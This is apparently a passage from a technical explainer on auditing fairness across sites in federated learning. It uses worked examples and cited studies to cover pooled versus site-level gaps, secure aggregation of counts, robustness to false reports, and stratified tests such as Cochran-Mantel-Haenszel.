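where $r_i$ is the rate that both groups share at site $i$. Any two sites must therefore have either the same rate or the same ratio of women to men.

An auditor can check for a common rate by testing for site parity and equal overall rates across sites, two of the three kinds of equality that Rychener and colleagues distinguish. If both hold, both groups have a single rate across all sites. The argument also works for whole score distributions. If women and men have the same distribution at each site, and all sites have the same distribution, then they also have the same distribution in the pool.

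How demanding this is depends on the measure. Under demographic parity, every hospital would have to refer the same fraction of its patients to a specialist, even if one served a much sicker population. Under equal opportunity, every hospital would have to refer the same fraction of the patients who need a specialist. Under calibration, patients with the same risk score would have to be equally likely to need a specialist at every hospital. A hospital network might well want equal opportunity and calibration across its sites for medical reasons.

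### What site gaps imply about the pooled gap

Wang and colleagues prove that site gaps alone reveal almost nothing about the pooled gap. Write $F_k$ for the size of the gap at site $k$ and $F$ for the size of the pooled gap, both ignoring the sign. For any target $C$ below 1, there are a model and a set of sites with

$$F_k = 0 \text{ for all } k, \quad \text{but} \quad F \ge C$$

Their construction is the extreme case described earlier, with site rates of 0% and 100% and almost complete separation between the groups.

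Conversely, there are a model and a set of sites with $F = 0$ but $F_k \ge C$ at every site. In this construction, half the sites by weight favour one group and half favour the other, so the gaps cancel. Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2026), in *FeDa4Fair*, call this the "illusion of fairness" and point out that it is harder to correct with more than two groups. For example, one site's model may disadvantage African-American people while another's disadvantages Asian people. Standard training methods correct for the group with the largest gap in the pool, so they can leave the other group's disadvantage in place.

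So no fixed formula of the form $F = \sum_k v_k F_k$ can give the pooled gap. Such a formula would make $F$ zero whenever all the site gaps are zero, but in the college example the site gaps are zero and the pooled gap is not. Keeping the signs of the site gaps would not help there, because the signed gaps are also zero. Rychener and colleagues prove a similar result for whole distributions of scores, which holds even if both groups have the same weight at each site. Distances between distributions are never negative, so adding up the site distances cannot reproduce a cancellation in the pool.

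Site gaps become more informative if the auditor also knows how differently the groups are spread. Wang and colleagues prove a bound for the measures they call *proper*, meaning that the model does not affect whom the auditor counts. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are proper, but calibration is not. The bound uses a heterogeneity coefficient, which in terms of site shares is

$$\beta = \max_k \left| \frac{w_{k,a}}{w_{k,b}} - 1 \right|$$

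If no site gap exceeds the tolerance $\tau$, the pooled gap is at most $\tau + \beta$. When both groups are spread across the sites in the same proportions, $\beta$ is zero, so the pooled gap is at most $\tau$.

The bound is useless for the paper's own example, a two-department college. Department A receives 90% of the women's applications and 10% of the men's, so the ratio of the shares is 9 and $\beta$ is 8. With no gap in either department, the theorem guarantees only that the pooled gap is at most 800 percentage points. The limit based on the dissimilarity index $D$ is 48 points, which is the actual gap.

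Wang and colleagues chose a coefficient that does not depend on the model, so that sites could calculate it before training one. The dissimilarity index has the same advantage, because rates never differ by more than 100 points and the pooled gap is therefore at most $\tau + D$. The index is also never more than half of $\beta$. It can be written as

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k w_{k,b} \left| \frac{w_{k,a}}{w_{k,b}} - 1 \right|$$

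which is half an average of terms whose maximum is $\beta$. The difference matters most when some sites are small. A clinic that treats 1% of the women and 0.1% of the men makes $\beta$ equal to at least 9. If the groups are otherwise spread as evenly as possible, $D$ is only 0.009.

The experiments in the same paper do little to test these theorems. Wang and colleagues trained a model to recognise smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, which they divided among ten simulated sites. When the sites were nearly alike, ordinary federated training left a pooled gap of 13.6 points between men and women. Reweighting the data at each site to balance the groups left a gap of 13.8 points. With sites this similar, site parity would have produced near parity in the pool, so the reweighting evidently did not achieve site parity. A method that penalised the pooled gap directly reduced it to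 6.4 points, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.8%.

### Measuring the disagreement in bits

Hamman and Dutta describe the relation between site and pooled results with *mutual information*, which measures how much learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If half of applicants are women, an unknown applicant's sex has one bit of uncertainty. If lenders approve all men and no women, knowing the decision removes that uncertainty, so sex and decision share one bit of information. If both groups have the same approval rate, knowing the decision doesn't reduce uncertainty about sex, and the mutual information is zero.

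Let $Z$ be the applicant's group, $\hat Y$ the decision and $S$ the site. Hamman and Dutta measure pooled disparity by $I(Z;\hat Y)$, the information that the decision gives about the group. They measure site disparity by $I(Z;\hat Y \mid S)$, the information it gives to someone who already knows the site, averaged over sites in proportion to their size. Three pairs of equally large lenders, two of them described earlier, show how these can agree or disagree:

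| Applicants and decisions | Site disparity | Pooled disparity | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men are spread evenly, and both lenders approve only men | 1 bit | 1 bit | Unique |
| One lender has 90% women and rejects everyone; the other has 90% men and approves everyone | 0 | 0.53 bits | Redundant |
| Women and men are spread evenly; one lender approves only men and the other only women | 1 bit | 0 | Masked |

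In the middle example, learning that an applicant got a loan raises the probability that the applicant is a man from 50% to 90%. The remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The decision therefore removed 0.53 of the original bit. Hamman and Dutta call this disparity *redundant* because the decision reveals only what the choice of lender already reveals. In the last example, neither the decision nor the lender alone reveals anything about the applicant's sex, but together they identify it. This disparity is *masked* from anyone who sees only the pooled decisions.

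Real data usually contain a mixture of all three. *Partial information decomposition*, a technique from information theory, separates them:

$$I(Z;\hat Y) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}$$

$$I(Z;\hat Y \mid S) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

The unique part is the smallest site disparity among all possible sets of records with the same pooled approval rates and site shares as the real one. Given those pooled figures, at least this much inequality within sites is unavoidable. The redundant part is the pooled disparity minus the unique part, and the masked part is the actual site disparity minus the unique part. None of the three parts can be negative.

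Hamman and Dutta use this to state exactly when one kind of parity leads to the other. Removing all disparity within sites also removes it from the pool if and only if the redundant part is zero, which is guaranteed when the groups have equal site shares. Parity in the pool leaves unequal treatment inside sites whenever the masked part is positive. Equal overall approval rates across sites guarantee that the redundant part is zero only if the masked part is also zero. Site parity makes the masked part zero, so site parity and equal site rates together produce parity in the pool, as argued above.

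Kitagawa's formula, by contrast, adds signed gaps, so its within-site part is zero for the lenders that favour opposite groups. The masked disparity there is a full bit, but that number doesn't explain the masking. For the two employers that both disadvantaged women by 10 points but had equal pooled rates, Kitagawa's formula shows both the disadvantage and what offset it. The decomposition in bits shows only 0.009 bits of masked disparity, which doesn't indicate which group is worse off.

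Bits are also hard to interpret as gaps. The college's 48-point gap is 0.17 bits, all of it redundant, while the lender example's 80-point gap is 0.53 bits. Hamman and Dutta prove that, for two groups of equal size, the gap is at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the pooled disparity. Even a disparity of 0.01 bits therefore guarantees only that the gap is no more than 14 points.

### The cost of parity at both levels

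Zhang, Han and colleagues note that a constant prediction has no gap anywhere, so a model can always satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds at every site and in the pool by giving everyone the same answer. The useful question is how much accuracy a better model must give up to satisfy them too.

Suppose the college's two departments were banks, its 200 applicants were applying for loans, and those it admitted were the ones who would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those applicants. The gap in approval rates would be zero at each bank but 48 points in the pool.

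Demographic parity at each bank therefore requires no wrong decisions. Parity in the pool does, because 26 women and 74 men would repay. Approving equal numbers of women and men means at least 48 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants, so accuracy is at most 76%. To have parity at both levels, the two banks must approve the same fraction of their applicants, because women and men are distributed differently between the banks. For any common rate between 20% and 80%, this means at least 60 wrong decisions, so accuracy is at most 70%. Equal opportunity requires no wrong decisions at either level, because the perfect model approves everyone who would repay. In practice, any accuracy lost by enforcing it comes from imperfect prediction.

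Hamman and Dutta formulate the general version as an optimisation problem that finds the highest accuracy possible when site disparity and pooled disparity must both stay below chosen limits. The problem is *convex*, so standard software can reliably solve it, and it requires only the numbers of people by site, group and true outcome. Accuracy depends mainly on the pooled limit when redundant disparity dominates, as in the bank example, and on the site limit when masked disparity dominates. The calculation allows for perfect prediction, so real models may not reach the accuracy it gives.

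*The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy trained models lose when they have to meet fairness limits. The sites first train a shared model in the usual way. Each site then counts how often each prediction occurs with each true outcome in each group and sends the counts to the server, which calculates the rates that meet the fairness limits with the least loss of accuracy. To reach its assigned rates, a site keeps the model's prediction with a certain probability and otherwise gives a fixed answer.

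They tried this on three datasets. Adult contains census records and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with one site for people with a doctorate and another for everyone else. ACSPublicCoverage concerns public health insurance and has one site for each of the 50 US states. HM10000 consists of 10,000 images of skin lesions, divided into five sites by patients' age. The groups are white and non-white people in the insurance data, and women and men in the other two. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by the average site gap and the pooled gap in percentage points:

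| Data and measure | No limits | Site limit only | Pooled limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 84.5%; 28.7; 22.6 | 81.0%; 4.4; 2.3 | 81.0%; 15.5; 0.3 | 81.0%; 3.9; 0.3 |
| ACSPublicCoverage, equal opportunity | 77.8%; 10.3; 6.2 | 76.5%; 4.8; 2.0 | 76.6%; 16.3; 0.1 | 76.4%; 4.1; 0.1 |
| HM10000, equalized odds | 75.4%; 42.1; 19.8 | 69.5%; 11.6; 16.1 | 74.9%; 24.1; 4.8 | 69.4%; 11.3; 5.6 |

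Imposing both limits lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 6 points, hardly more than whichever single limit lowered it more. But a single limit often failed to achieve the other kind of parity. In the insurance data, limiting only the pooled gap nearly eliminated it but raised the average gap within states from 10.3 to 16.3 points. For the skin images, limiting only the site gaps left a pooled gap of 16.1 points. The site limit did reduce the pooled gap on Adult, but Adult is a weak test because few people have doctorates, so one of its two sites makes up nearly the whole pool.

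Duan and colleagues also varied the proportion of women at each of the five skin-image sites while limiting site gaps to five points. Reducing the permitted pooled gap from 30 points to five did not lower accuracy when women made up 40% of patients at every site. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points when their proportion ranged from 20% to 60%, and by 1.8 points when it ranged from 10% to 90%. This fits the theory, since site parity already limits the pooled gap when the groups are distributed similarly across sites.

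Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoGoFair*, found no such increase. They split Adult, CelebA and ENEM, a dataset from Brazil's national school exam, into five simulated sites each and adjusted the decisions of trained models. Approximately satisfying demographic parity both at each site and in the pool lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 points when the mix of groups differed most between sites, and by 1.8 to 2.9 points when the sites were nearly alike. After adjustment, the worst site gap in these two settings was about two to five points, and the pooled gap was three points or less.

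A likely reason is that they gave the sites different proportions of each group, but women at one site would still tend to resemble women at another. A model then has similar rates for women at every site, and likewise for men, so one correction can reduce both the site gaps and the pooled gap. On Adult, before correction, the worst site gap was 19.2 points and the pooled gap was 17.6. Such a split barely tests the case in which site and pooled results disagree. According to Heilmann and colleagues, real federated datasets with conflicting biases are extremely rare, which is why researchers construct their own.

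The experiments in *FedFACT* include a harder split, in which sites differ in both their mix of groups and the relation between group and outcome. On this split, approximate demographic parity at both the site and pooled levels reduced accuracy by 4.7 points on Compas, a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend, and by 4.0 points on Adult. When only the mix of groups differed, the reductions were 2.4 and 1.8 points. On CelebA and ENEM, accuracy fell by about two points or less, and the reduction was almost the same under both splits.

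These corrections use each person's group and site to make decisions, so two people with identical records can face different rules because one is a woman and the other a man. A lender or employer may not be allowed to do that. *FedFACT* also has a version that builds the limits into training and does not use the person's group to make decisions. On the harder split, this version lost 7.7 points of accuracy on Compas, compared with 4.7 for the version that uses group, and 6.8 on ENEM, compared with 1.5. On Adult, the losses were almost the same. The two versions also differ in other ways, so ignoring group may not explain all of the extra loss.

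## What a server can recover from the summaries sites send

Whether a server can calculate the pooled gap depends on what the sites send. Two obvious protocols that look similar can produce very different results.

### Averaging gaps and adding counts

In the first protocol, each site calculates its selection rates for women and men, subtracts one from the other and sends the difference. The server averages the differences, perhaps giving larger sites more weight. In the second, each site sends a count summary, which gives the numbers of women, women selected, men and men selected. The server adds up each count across sites before calculating the two selection rates and the difference between them.

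In the two-department college, both departments send a gap of 0 under the first protocol, so the server's average is 0. Under the second, department A sends (90, 18, 10, 2) and department B sends (10, 8, 90, 72). The totals are (100, 26, 100, 74), which give rates of 26% and 74% and a gap of −48 points. A registrar with all the files in one office would get the same result, because adding the counts is equivalent to counting the combined files. If $s_{k,a}$ is the number of people selected from group $a$ at site $k$, then

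$$r_a = \frac{\sum_k s_{k,a}}{\sum_k n_{k,a}}$$

The first protocol loses the necessary information when each site subtracts one group's rate from the other's. A department that admits 20% of both groups sends the same 0 as one that admits 80% of both, so the server cannot tell that one is stricter. The composition part depends on this difference and on which group applied where, which the server also doesn't know. Changing the weights doesn't help, since both gaps are 0. Weighting the gaps by mean site shares would give the within-site part, but the server would need the group sizes to calculate those weights.

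A site with only one group, such as a hospital that treats only women, has no gap to send, so the average leaves it out even if it treats half the women in the audit. The server can still add its counts to the totals.

Some current systems use single scores or averages for other purposes. In *Fairis* (2026), a method for training shared models, each site sends one fairness score, which the server uses to set that site's weight in the model. The scores reveal which sites are more biased than others, but not the group statistics needed for a pooled gap. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, describe a monitoring system for hiring that combines results across jobs, departments or companies in two ways. If unit $u$ has $n_u$ applicants and a result of $T_u$, and there are $U$ units, the two averages are

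$$T_{\text{micro}} = \frac{\sum_u n_u T_u}{\sum_u n_u}, \qquad T_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_u T_u$$

They recommend reporting both the micro-average and the macro-average, since a large neutral unit can hide a disadvantage in several small ones in the micro-average. But if $T_u$ is the gap between groups in unit $u$, both averages are zero for the college. The micro-average equals a group's pooled rate only if $T_u$ is that group's selection rate and $n_u$ counts only that group's members.

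Averaging each group's rates separately and then subtracting can also fail if the server ignores group sizes. Biswas and colleagues tested this with a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Among people in healthcare, it labelled 42% of women and 57% of men as physicians. The researchers divided the biographies unevenly among 20 auditors and set a tolerance of five points for the gap between women and men. The model wrongly passed in 15% of runs when the server used the median of the auditors' rates for each group, and in 20% when it used a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest fifth of the rates before averaging. Every auditor reported honestly, and adding their counts would have given the true gap each time.

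A site can send just one number if it divides by the pooled group totals. Wang and colleagues use this method in training. In the college example, the server first adds up the group sizes and tells the departments that there are 100 women and 100 men. Each department then divides its admissions by these totals instead of its own. Department A sends $18/100 - 2/100$, or +16 points, and B sends $8/100 - 72/100$, or −64 points. These add up to the pooled gap of −48 points. A admits 20% of each group, so its +16 does not mean that it favours women. The figure is positive because most of the women applied to A, so A contributes more to their pooled rate than to the men's.

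### Which summaries are enough

The same approach works for any measure that the server can calculate from totals. The table lists what each site has to send for each group:

| Measure | Summary for each group | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates and impact ratios | Number of people; number selected | Exact |
| Equal opportunity | Number qualified; number of those selected | Exact |
| Equalized odds | The same two counts for the qualified, and again for the unqualified | Exact |
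| Calibration of a yes-or-no decision | Number selected; number of those who are qualified | Exact |
| Mean score | Number of people; sum of their scores | Exact |
| Share above the pooled median | Histogram of scores, or a count in a second round | Approximate from a histogram; exact once the server has the median |
| AUC, a measure of ranking | One histogram for the qualified and one for the unqualified | Approximate |

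With two groups, selection rates therefore require four counts per site, and equalized odds requires eight. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) likewise finds that sums introduce no error for the accuracy of a fixed yes-or-no rule, or for the two rates behind equal opportunity and calibration. The measures in the last two rows are harder to recover because they depend on how people at one site compare with people at another.

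### Shares above a pooled median

Suppose site A has 90 women and 10 men, and site B has 10 women and 90 men. An assessment gives scores between 40 and 50 at site A and between 60 and 70 at site B. Within each site, women and men have the same distribution of scores, so half of each group is above the site's own median. An auditor who compared these shares would find no gap at either site.

In the pool, 100 people score below 50 and 100 score above 60, so the median lies between the two groups, with everyone at A below it and everyone at B above it. As a result, 10% of women and 90% of men score above the pooled median, a gap of 80 percentage points. New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools use a median in this way.

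The server can find the median from histograms. If each site reports how many women and men score in each ten-point band, the totals are 100 people in the 40s and 100 in the 60s, so the median lies between those bands. Usually the median falls inside a well-filled band, and the server has to estimate how many people in that band are above it. To avoid estimating, the server can announce a cut-off in a second round and have each site count the people above it. The server can also search for the median by asking how many people score above 50, then above 25 or 75, and so on. On a scale from 0 to 100, ten such questions narrow it down to a tenth of a point.

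Once the server has fixed a cut-off, it can treat scoring above it as being selected and apply Kitagawa's formula again. At a cut-off of 55, the rates are 0% for both groups at A and 100% for both at B, so the whole pooled gap comes from composition. The mean scores also differ. If scores are spread evenly within each site's range, women average 47 points and men 63.

### Rankings across sites

AUC (the area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who needs treatment, has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Perfect ranking gives 1, and a score unrelated to need gives 0.5. An auditor can calculate AUC separately for women and men to check whether the score ranks one group's patients better than the other's.

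In the pool, many of these pairs consist of people from different sites. Let $p_j$ be the fraction of a group's positive cases at site $j$, $q_k$ the fraction of its negative cases at site $k$, and $A_{jk}$ the probability that a positive case from $j$ outscores a negative case from $k$. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_j \sum_k p_j\, q_k\, A_{jk}$$

Site $k$ can calculate only $A_{kk}$ from its own records. If a group is spread evenly over ten sites, a tenth of its pairs come from the same site, and the ten site AUCs contain no information about the other pairs.

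Suppose a score ranks patients perfectly within each of two hospitals, but on different scales. At hospital A, positive cases score 40 and negative cases score 30. At hospital B, they score 80 and 70. A group treated only at A has a pooled AUC of 1. A second group, with its positive and negative cases each split evenly between the hospitals, has a pooled AUC of 0.75, because in a quarter of its pairs of one positive and one negative case, a positive case from A scores 40 and a negative case from B scores 70. An audit of pooled AUCs would find that the score ranks the second group's patients much less accurately, although every site AUC is 1.

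Pooling can also make a poor score look good. Suppose everyone at A scores 20 and everyone at B scores 60, whether or not they need treatment. The score is useless within either hospital, so both site AUCs are 0.5 (ties count as half). But if 90% of the positive cases are at B and 90% of the negative cases are at A, the pooled AUC is 0.90. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) has a similar example that uses position on a map to distinguish areas with many points from areas with few. The AUC is 0.73 for the whole region but 0.47 and 0.50 in its two parts. According to *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018), a pooled curve can lie above or below the curves for separate strata even when a test is equally accurate in all of them.

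To estimate a group's pooled AUC, the server adds up the sites' score histograms for positive and for negative cases. The estimate is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case is in a higher band, plus half the share in which both are in the same band. If scores vary fairly smoothly, doubling the number of bands reduces Cormode and Markov's bound on the error to about a quarter. Xu and Cormode (2025), in *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves*, recover the whole ROC curve, which shows the shares of positive and negative cases above each possible cut-off. With about 100 points from each score distribution, the area between their curve and the true one was often close to 0.001. They note that averaging the sites' curves does not generally give the pooled curve when sites differ. Schalk et al. (2022), in *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by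 a modified ROC-GLM*, fitted a smooth curve without pooling records and obtained an AUC of 0.6875, compared with 0.6919 from the pooled scores.

### Real differences and mismatched scales

How much the AUC gap between the two groups matters depends on how people use the scores. A patient who scores 40 at hospital A needs treatment, while one who scores 70 at hospital B does not. If each hospital treats its own highest scorers, this mismatch harms nobody, and the gap is an artefact of comparing scores across hospitals, which no doctor does. But a regional programme that ranks all patients on one list would put patients from B who don't need treatment ahead of patients from A who do.

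An auditor can look for mismatched scales by checking whether people with the same score have similar outcomes at every site. This requires only counts of people and outcomes in each score band. The check would not work in the median example, because the two sites' scores don't overlap. There, the auditor would need outcomes as well as scores, to see whether people who scored 65 at B later did better than people who scored 45 at A. If they did, the difference in scores reflects a real difference between the sites, but if both groups did equally well, the scales don't match.

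Standardising scores by site, by subtracting the site's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, would remove the 80-point gap in the median example, because women and men would then have the same distribution of scores everywhere. It would also remove the evidence if an employer had sent most of its women to a branch whose assessors marked everyone low. Dividing by the standard deviation also rescales the gap at each site, so a two-point gap at a site with a standard deviation of 2 would look as large as a ten-point gap at a site with a standard deviation of 10.

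Converting scores to percentiles within each site has a similar drawback, since it treats the sites' populations as alike. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital need treatment and 90% at another do, and both hospitals rank their patients perfectly. A patient at the 85th percentile of the first hospital does not need treatment, but one at the 15th percentile of the second does. Ranking everyone by percentile would put the patient who doesn't need treatment ahead of the one who does, even if the hospitals' original scores matched.

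Medical researchers face the same choice when they test a biomarker at several centres. *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization* (2019) contrasts the pooled AUC, which can include differences between centres, with a centre-adjusted AUC, which summarises how well the biomarker separates cases from controls within each centre.

### Totals without site figures

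Some sites will not want to send even four counts, because the counts reveal their selection rates. *Secure aggregation* lets a server calculate the totals without learning any one site's numbers. Each site masks its numbers with random values that cancel when the server adds the masked numbers together.

Suppose three employers hired 30, 12 and 50 women. Each pair of employers secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 700 for the first and second employers, 250 for the first and third, and 410 for the second and third, the employers send

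$$30 + 700 + 250 = 980, \qquad 12 - 700 + 410 = -278, \qquad 50 - 250 - 410 = -610$$

These add up to 92, the true total. Real protocols draw the masks from a much larger range, so that a masked value reveals nothing by itself.

Cormode and Markov point out that anyone who knows all the inputs except one can subtract them from the total to find the last. With only two sites, each can always find the other's input this way. Privacy noise can reduce the risk, but it also reduces accuracy.

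A server can compute the pooled gap from the totals alone, but not the gap at each site. The college admitted 26 of 100 women and 74 of 100 men. Those totals would be the same if each department had received applications from 50 women and 50 men and admitted 13 of the women and 37 of the men. Each department would then have a gap of 48 points, whereas the original departments have none.

A second round can recover some of the missing detail. After the server announces the group totals, each site can calculate its share of each group and multiply its gap by the mean of the two shares. These products add up to Kitagawa's within-site part, so the server can collect them under the same masking. The total is 0 for the original college and −48 points for the other. Because gaps in opposite directions could still cancel, each site could also send a masked 1 if its gap exceeds the tolerance and a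 masked 0 if it doesn't. The sum gives the number of sites that fail, but not which ones. But each additional total gives participants another figure from which to subtract what they know.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) uses encryption instead of masks. Each site encrypts four counts, and the server adds them up without decrypting them. A minimum number of participants must then cooperate to decrypt the totals. A round of checking took about 13 seconds with ten simulated sites and about three minutes with 100.

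### False reports

Adding counts gives the right answer only if the counts are correct. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier design in which auditors share their queries and the model's answers, which generally makes their estimates more accurate. Patient records and job applications are too sensitive to share like this, so Biswas and colleagues have auditors exchange only counts. As a result, no auditor can check another's figures.

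In an experiment with online comments, the spread between 20 auditors' own estimates grew from 0.14 to 1.81 as their data became more uneven. Adding their count summaries gives the exact gap for the combined comments, however unevenly they are divided. But the sum is easy to manipulate. In one test, the model flagged as toxic 21% of comments that mentioned Christians and 44% of those that mentioned Muslims, a gap of 23 points. When two dishonest auditors joined the 20 honest ones and sent invented counts, the estimated gap fell within the five-point tolerance. With a third, it crossed zero. None of the invented reports was larger than the largest honest one.

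False reports are hard to spot because an honest site can also have an unusual mix of people. Medians and trimmed means limit the influence of all extreme reports, including those from honest sites whose populations differ from the rest.

Biswas and colleagues instead compare each participant's new reports with its earlier ones. The audit runs in rounds, and each participant may add only a fixed number of cases per round, so no single report can dominate the total. An honest participant samples at random from the same records every round, so its group mix and selection rates should vary only by chance. If a dishonest participant keeps adjusting its numbers to offset everyone else's, its new reports become inconsistent with its earlier ones. The other participants then give its new reports less weight but do not exclude it.

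They tested this on the biographies, with 20 honest participants and between one and 19 dishonest ones. The table gives the share of audits that wrongly cleared the model:

| Model's true gap | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 points | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| 6 points | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |
| All three | 97% | 24% | 41% | 3% |

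The check also reduced the average error in the estimated gap from 15.8 points to 3.4. Even when 19 of the 39 participants (49%) were dishonest, it never cleared either model with a larger gap. But it cleared the model with the six-point gap in 20% of those runs, because a shift of just over one point is enough to change that result.

The simulation favors the check in some respects. The honest participants drew from fixed records, but a real hospital's patients change with the seasons, which could make its honest reports look inconsistent. The dishonest participants adapted their reports every round and did not collude. A participant that repeated the same lie would look consistent, although it could not respond to the others' reports. The check also requires each participant's separate reports, which secure aggregation would hide. Biswas and colleagues suggest both checking and adding the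 reports inside a multi-party computation.

Cryptographic proofs can rule out some errors, but they can't establish that the records are genuine. Ali and colleagues require each site to prove that its counts lie within a valid range. This would expose a site that claimed to have selected 300 of its 200 applicants, but not one that reported selecting 150 when it had selected only 30.

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. They split 32,768 mortgage applications from 2022 US records into 32 batches, produced a proof of each batch's counts in under four seconds, and added up the counts. The resulting gap between white and non-white applicants in a model's decisions was within 0.3 points of the gap in the full test data. A bank that removed awkward applications beforehand could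 still produce valid proofs. Uddin and colleagues propose that banks commit to a dataset when they file their mandatory reports, before an examiner draws a random sample from it, but they have not yet implemented this.

### People who do not take part

A site with honest staff can still have incomplete counts if people decline to state their ethnicity or sexual orientation. He, Baranowska and colleagues argue that the AI Act's exception for sensitive data covers only the development of a system, so monitoring one already in use depends on applicants' consent under the GDPR. In their design, an independent third party asks for the data after applicants have received their results, and the employer never learns who agreed. A European job platform used this design to process 1,778,532 applications in about 46 minutes, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

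Willingness to take part is harder to predict. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers about it in two ways. When respondents ranked the features of an audit directly, they put the most weight on privacy, such as which data the audit collected and how it protected them. When they chose between complete schemes, the fairness goal and the payment mattered more. Respondents were also more willing to join schemes that asked for more data, possibly because they thought their contribution would be more useful. These were choices in a questionnaire, so actual participation may differ.

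Uneven participation can distort the pooled gap even when every site's gap is correct. Suppose only half of the women who applied to the college's department A agree to take part, regardless of whether they were admitted, while everyone else agrees. Department A's data then include 45 women, 9 of them admitted, so its rate for women is still 20%. But the pooled rate for women rises from 26% to 31% (17 out of 55), and the pooled gap shrinks from 48 points to 43. The server cannot correct this unless another source provides the number of women who applied to each department.

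## What small numbers, suppressed cells and privacy noise do to the result

An auditor who reports parity at every site usually means that each site's gap was within a tolerance, or that none was statistically significant. Either can be true even if the same process disadvantages one group at every site. A clear gap in the pooled data then looks like Simpson's paradox but comes from the disadvantage within each site.

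### Twenty sites that all pass

Suppose 20 employers use the same hiring test. Each receives applications from 50 women and 50 men and hires 21 of the women (42%) and 25 of the men (50%). The impact ratio is 84%, so every employer passes the four-fifths rule.

To test for significance, an auditor divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. If both groups have the same true rate $p$, the result is

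$$z = \frac{r_a - r_b}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_a}+\frac{1}{n_b}\right)}}$$

By convention, a gap is significant if $z$ is beyond ±1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time. At one employer, the best estimate of $p$ is 46%, the standard error is 10 points and $z$ is −0.8. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 42% of the time. The 20 employers together hired 420 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men. For these totals, the standard error is 2.2 points and $z$ is −3.6, which would happen by chance about three times in 10,000.

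The gap is 8 points at each employer and in the pool. Women and men are spread across the employers in the same proportions, so the composition part is zero and the whole gap arises within sites. Pooling only makes the estimate more precise. The impact ratio is also 84% at both levels, so an auditor who used only the four-fifths rule would see no disagreement between the site and pooled results.

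Real employers would not have identical figures, even if the true rates were 42% and 50% at all 20. About eight would fail the four-fifths rule by chance, two or three would have a statistically significant gap, and women would have the higher rate at three or four. A reader might mistake this variation for real differences between employers.

### Combining site gaps without composition

Pooling the counts adds precision but also brings in the composition part. The *Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test* combines the evidence from all the sites without doing so. At each site, it compares the number of women selected with the number expected if the site had selected women and men at the same rate. The difference between the two is

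$$\frac{n_{k,a}\,n_{k,b}}{N_k}\,(r_{k,a}-r_{k,b})$$

where $N_k$ is the number of people at site $k$. Each site therefore contributes its own gap, with more weight if it is large and has a balanced mix of groups. The auditor adds up these differences and divides by the standard deviation that chance would give the sum. The square of the result is the CMH statistic.

Each employer in the example hired 21 women when 23 were expected. Across all 20 employers, the shortfall is 40 women, the standard deviation is 11.2 and $z$ is again −3.6. The test also suits federated audits, because each site needs to send only its difference and variance, and a server can sum each across sites under secure aggregation.

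A second test checks whether the sites differ from one another. The *Breslow–Day test* estimates a common odds ratio for all the sites and measures how far each site's selections depart from it. The table applies both tests to the 20 employers, the two-department college, and the two employers from earlier whose gaps of −10 and +10 points cancelled:

| Example | Pooled gap | CMH test | Breslow–Day test |
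|---|---|---|---|
| 20 employers | −8 points | Significant ($z = -3.6$) | No sign of a difference (0) |
| College | −48 points | No sign of a gap (0) | No sign of a difference (0) |
| Opposed gaps | 0 | No sign of a gap (0) | Significant (22, where 3.8 is enough) |

Neither test detects anything in the college, because there is no gap in either department. An auditor still has to add up the counts to learn that women trail by 48 points overall. The Breslow–Day test does not detect differences in how men and women are distributed across departments either, and Washington University in St. Louis' *Example of Mantel-Haenzel strata test* warns against using it to check for Simpson's paradox.

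The last row shows the main weakness of the CMH test. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, cautions that the test has low power when sites' gaps point in opposite directions. So a nonsignificant result can mean either that there are no gaps or that they offset one another.

The CMH test can also show how weak the evidence for a reversal is. In the earlier table of two employers, women led by two points at each but trailed by 46 points in the pool. The pooled gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the test gives a $z$ of only 0.7 for women's lead, which chance could easily produce. An auditor therefore could not be confident that women were ahead at either employer.

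A non-significant Breslow–Day result is weak evidence that sites are alike. According to SAS, the test needs a fairly large sample at every site, whereas the CMH test needs only a large total sample. If half of the 20 employers favoured men by 8 points and the other half favoured women by 8, the Breslow–Day test would detect the difference only about half the time. Kwon (2014), in *Appropriateness of Aggregation in Adverse Impact Analysis*, simulated conditions typical of employment cases and found that the test had poor power in most of them. Kwon recommends it only when there are many samples and each is large.

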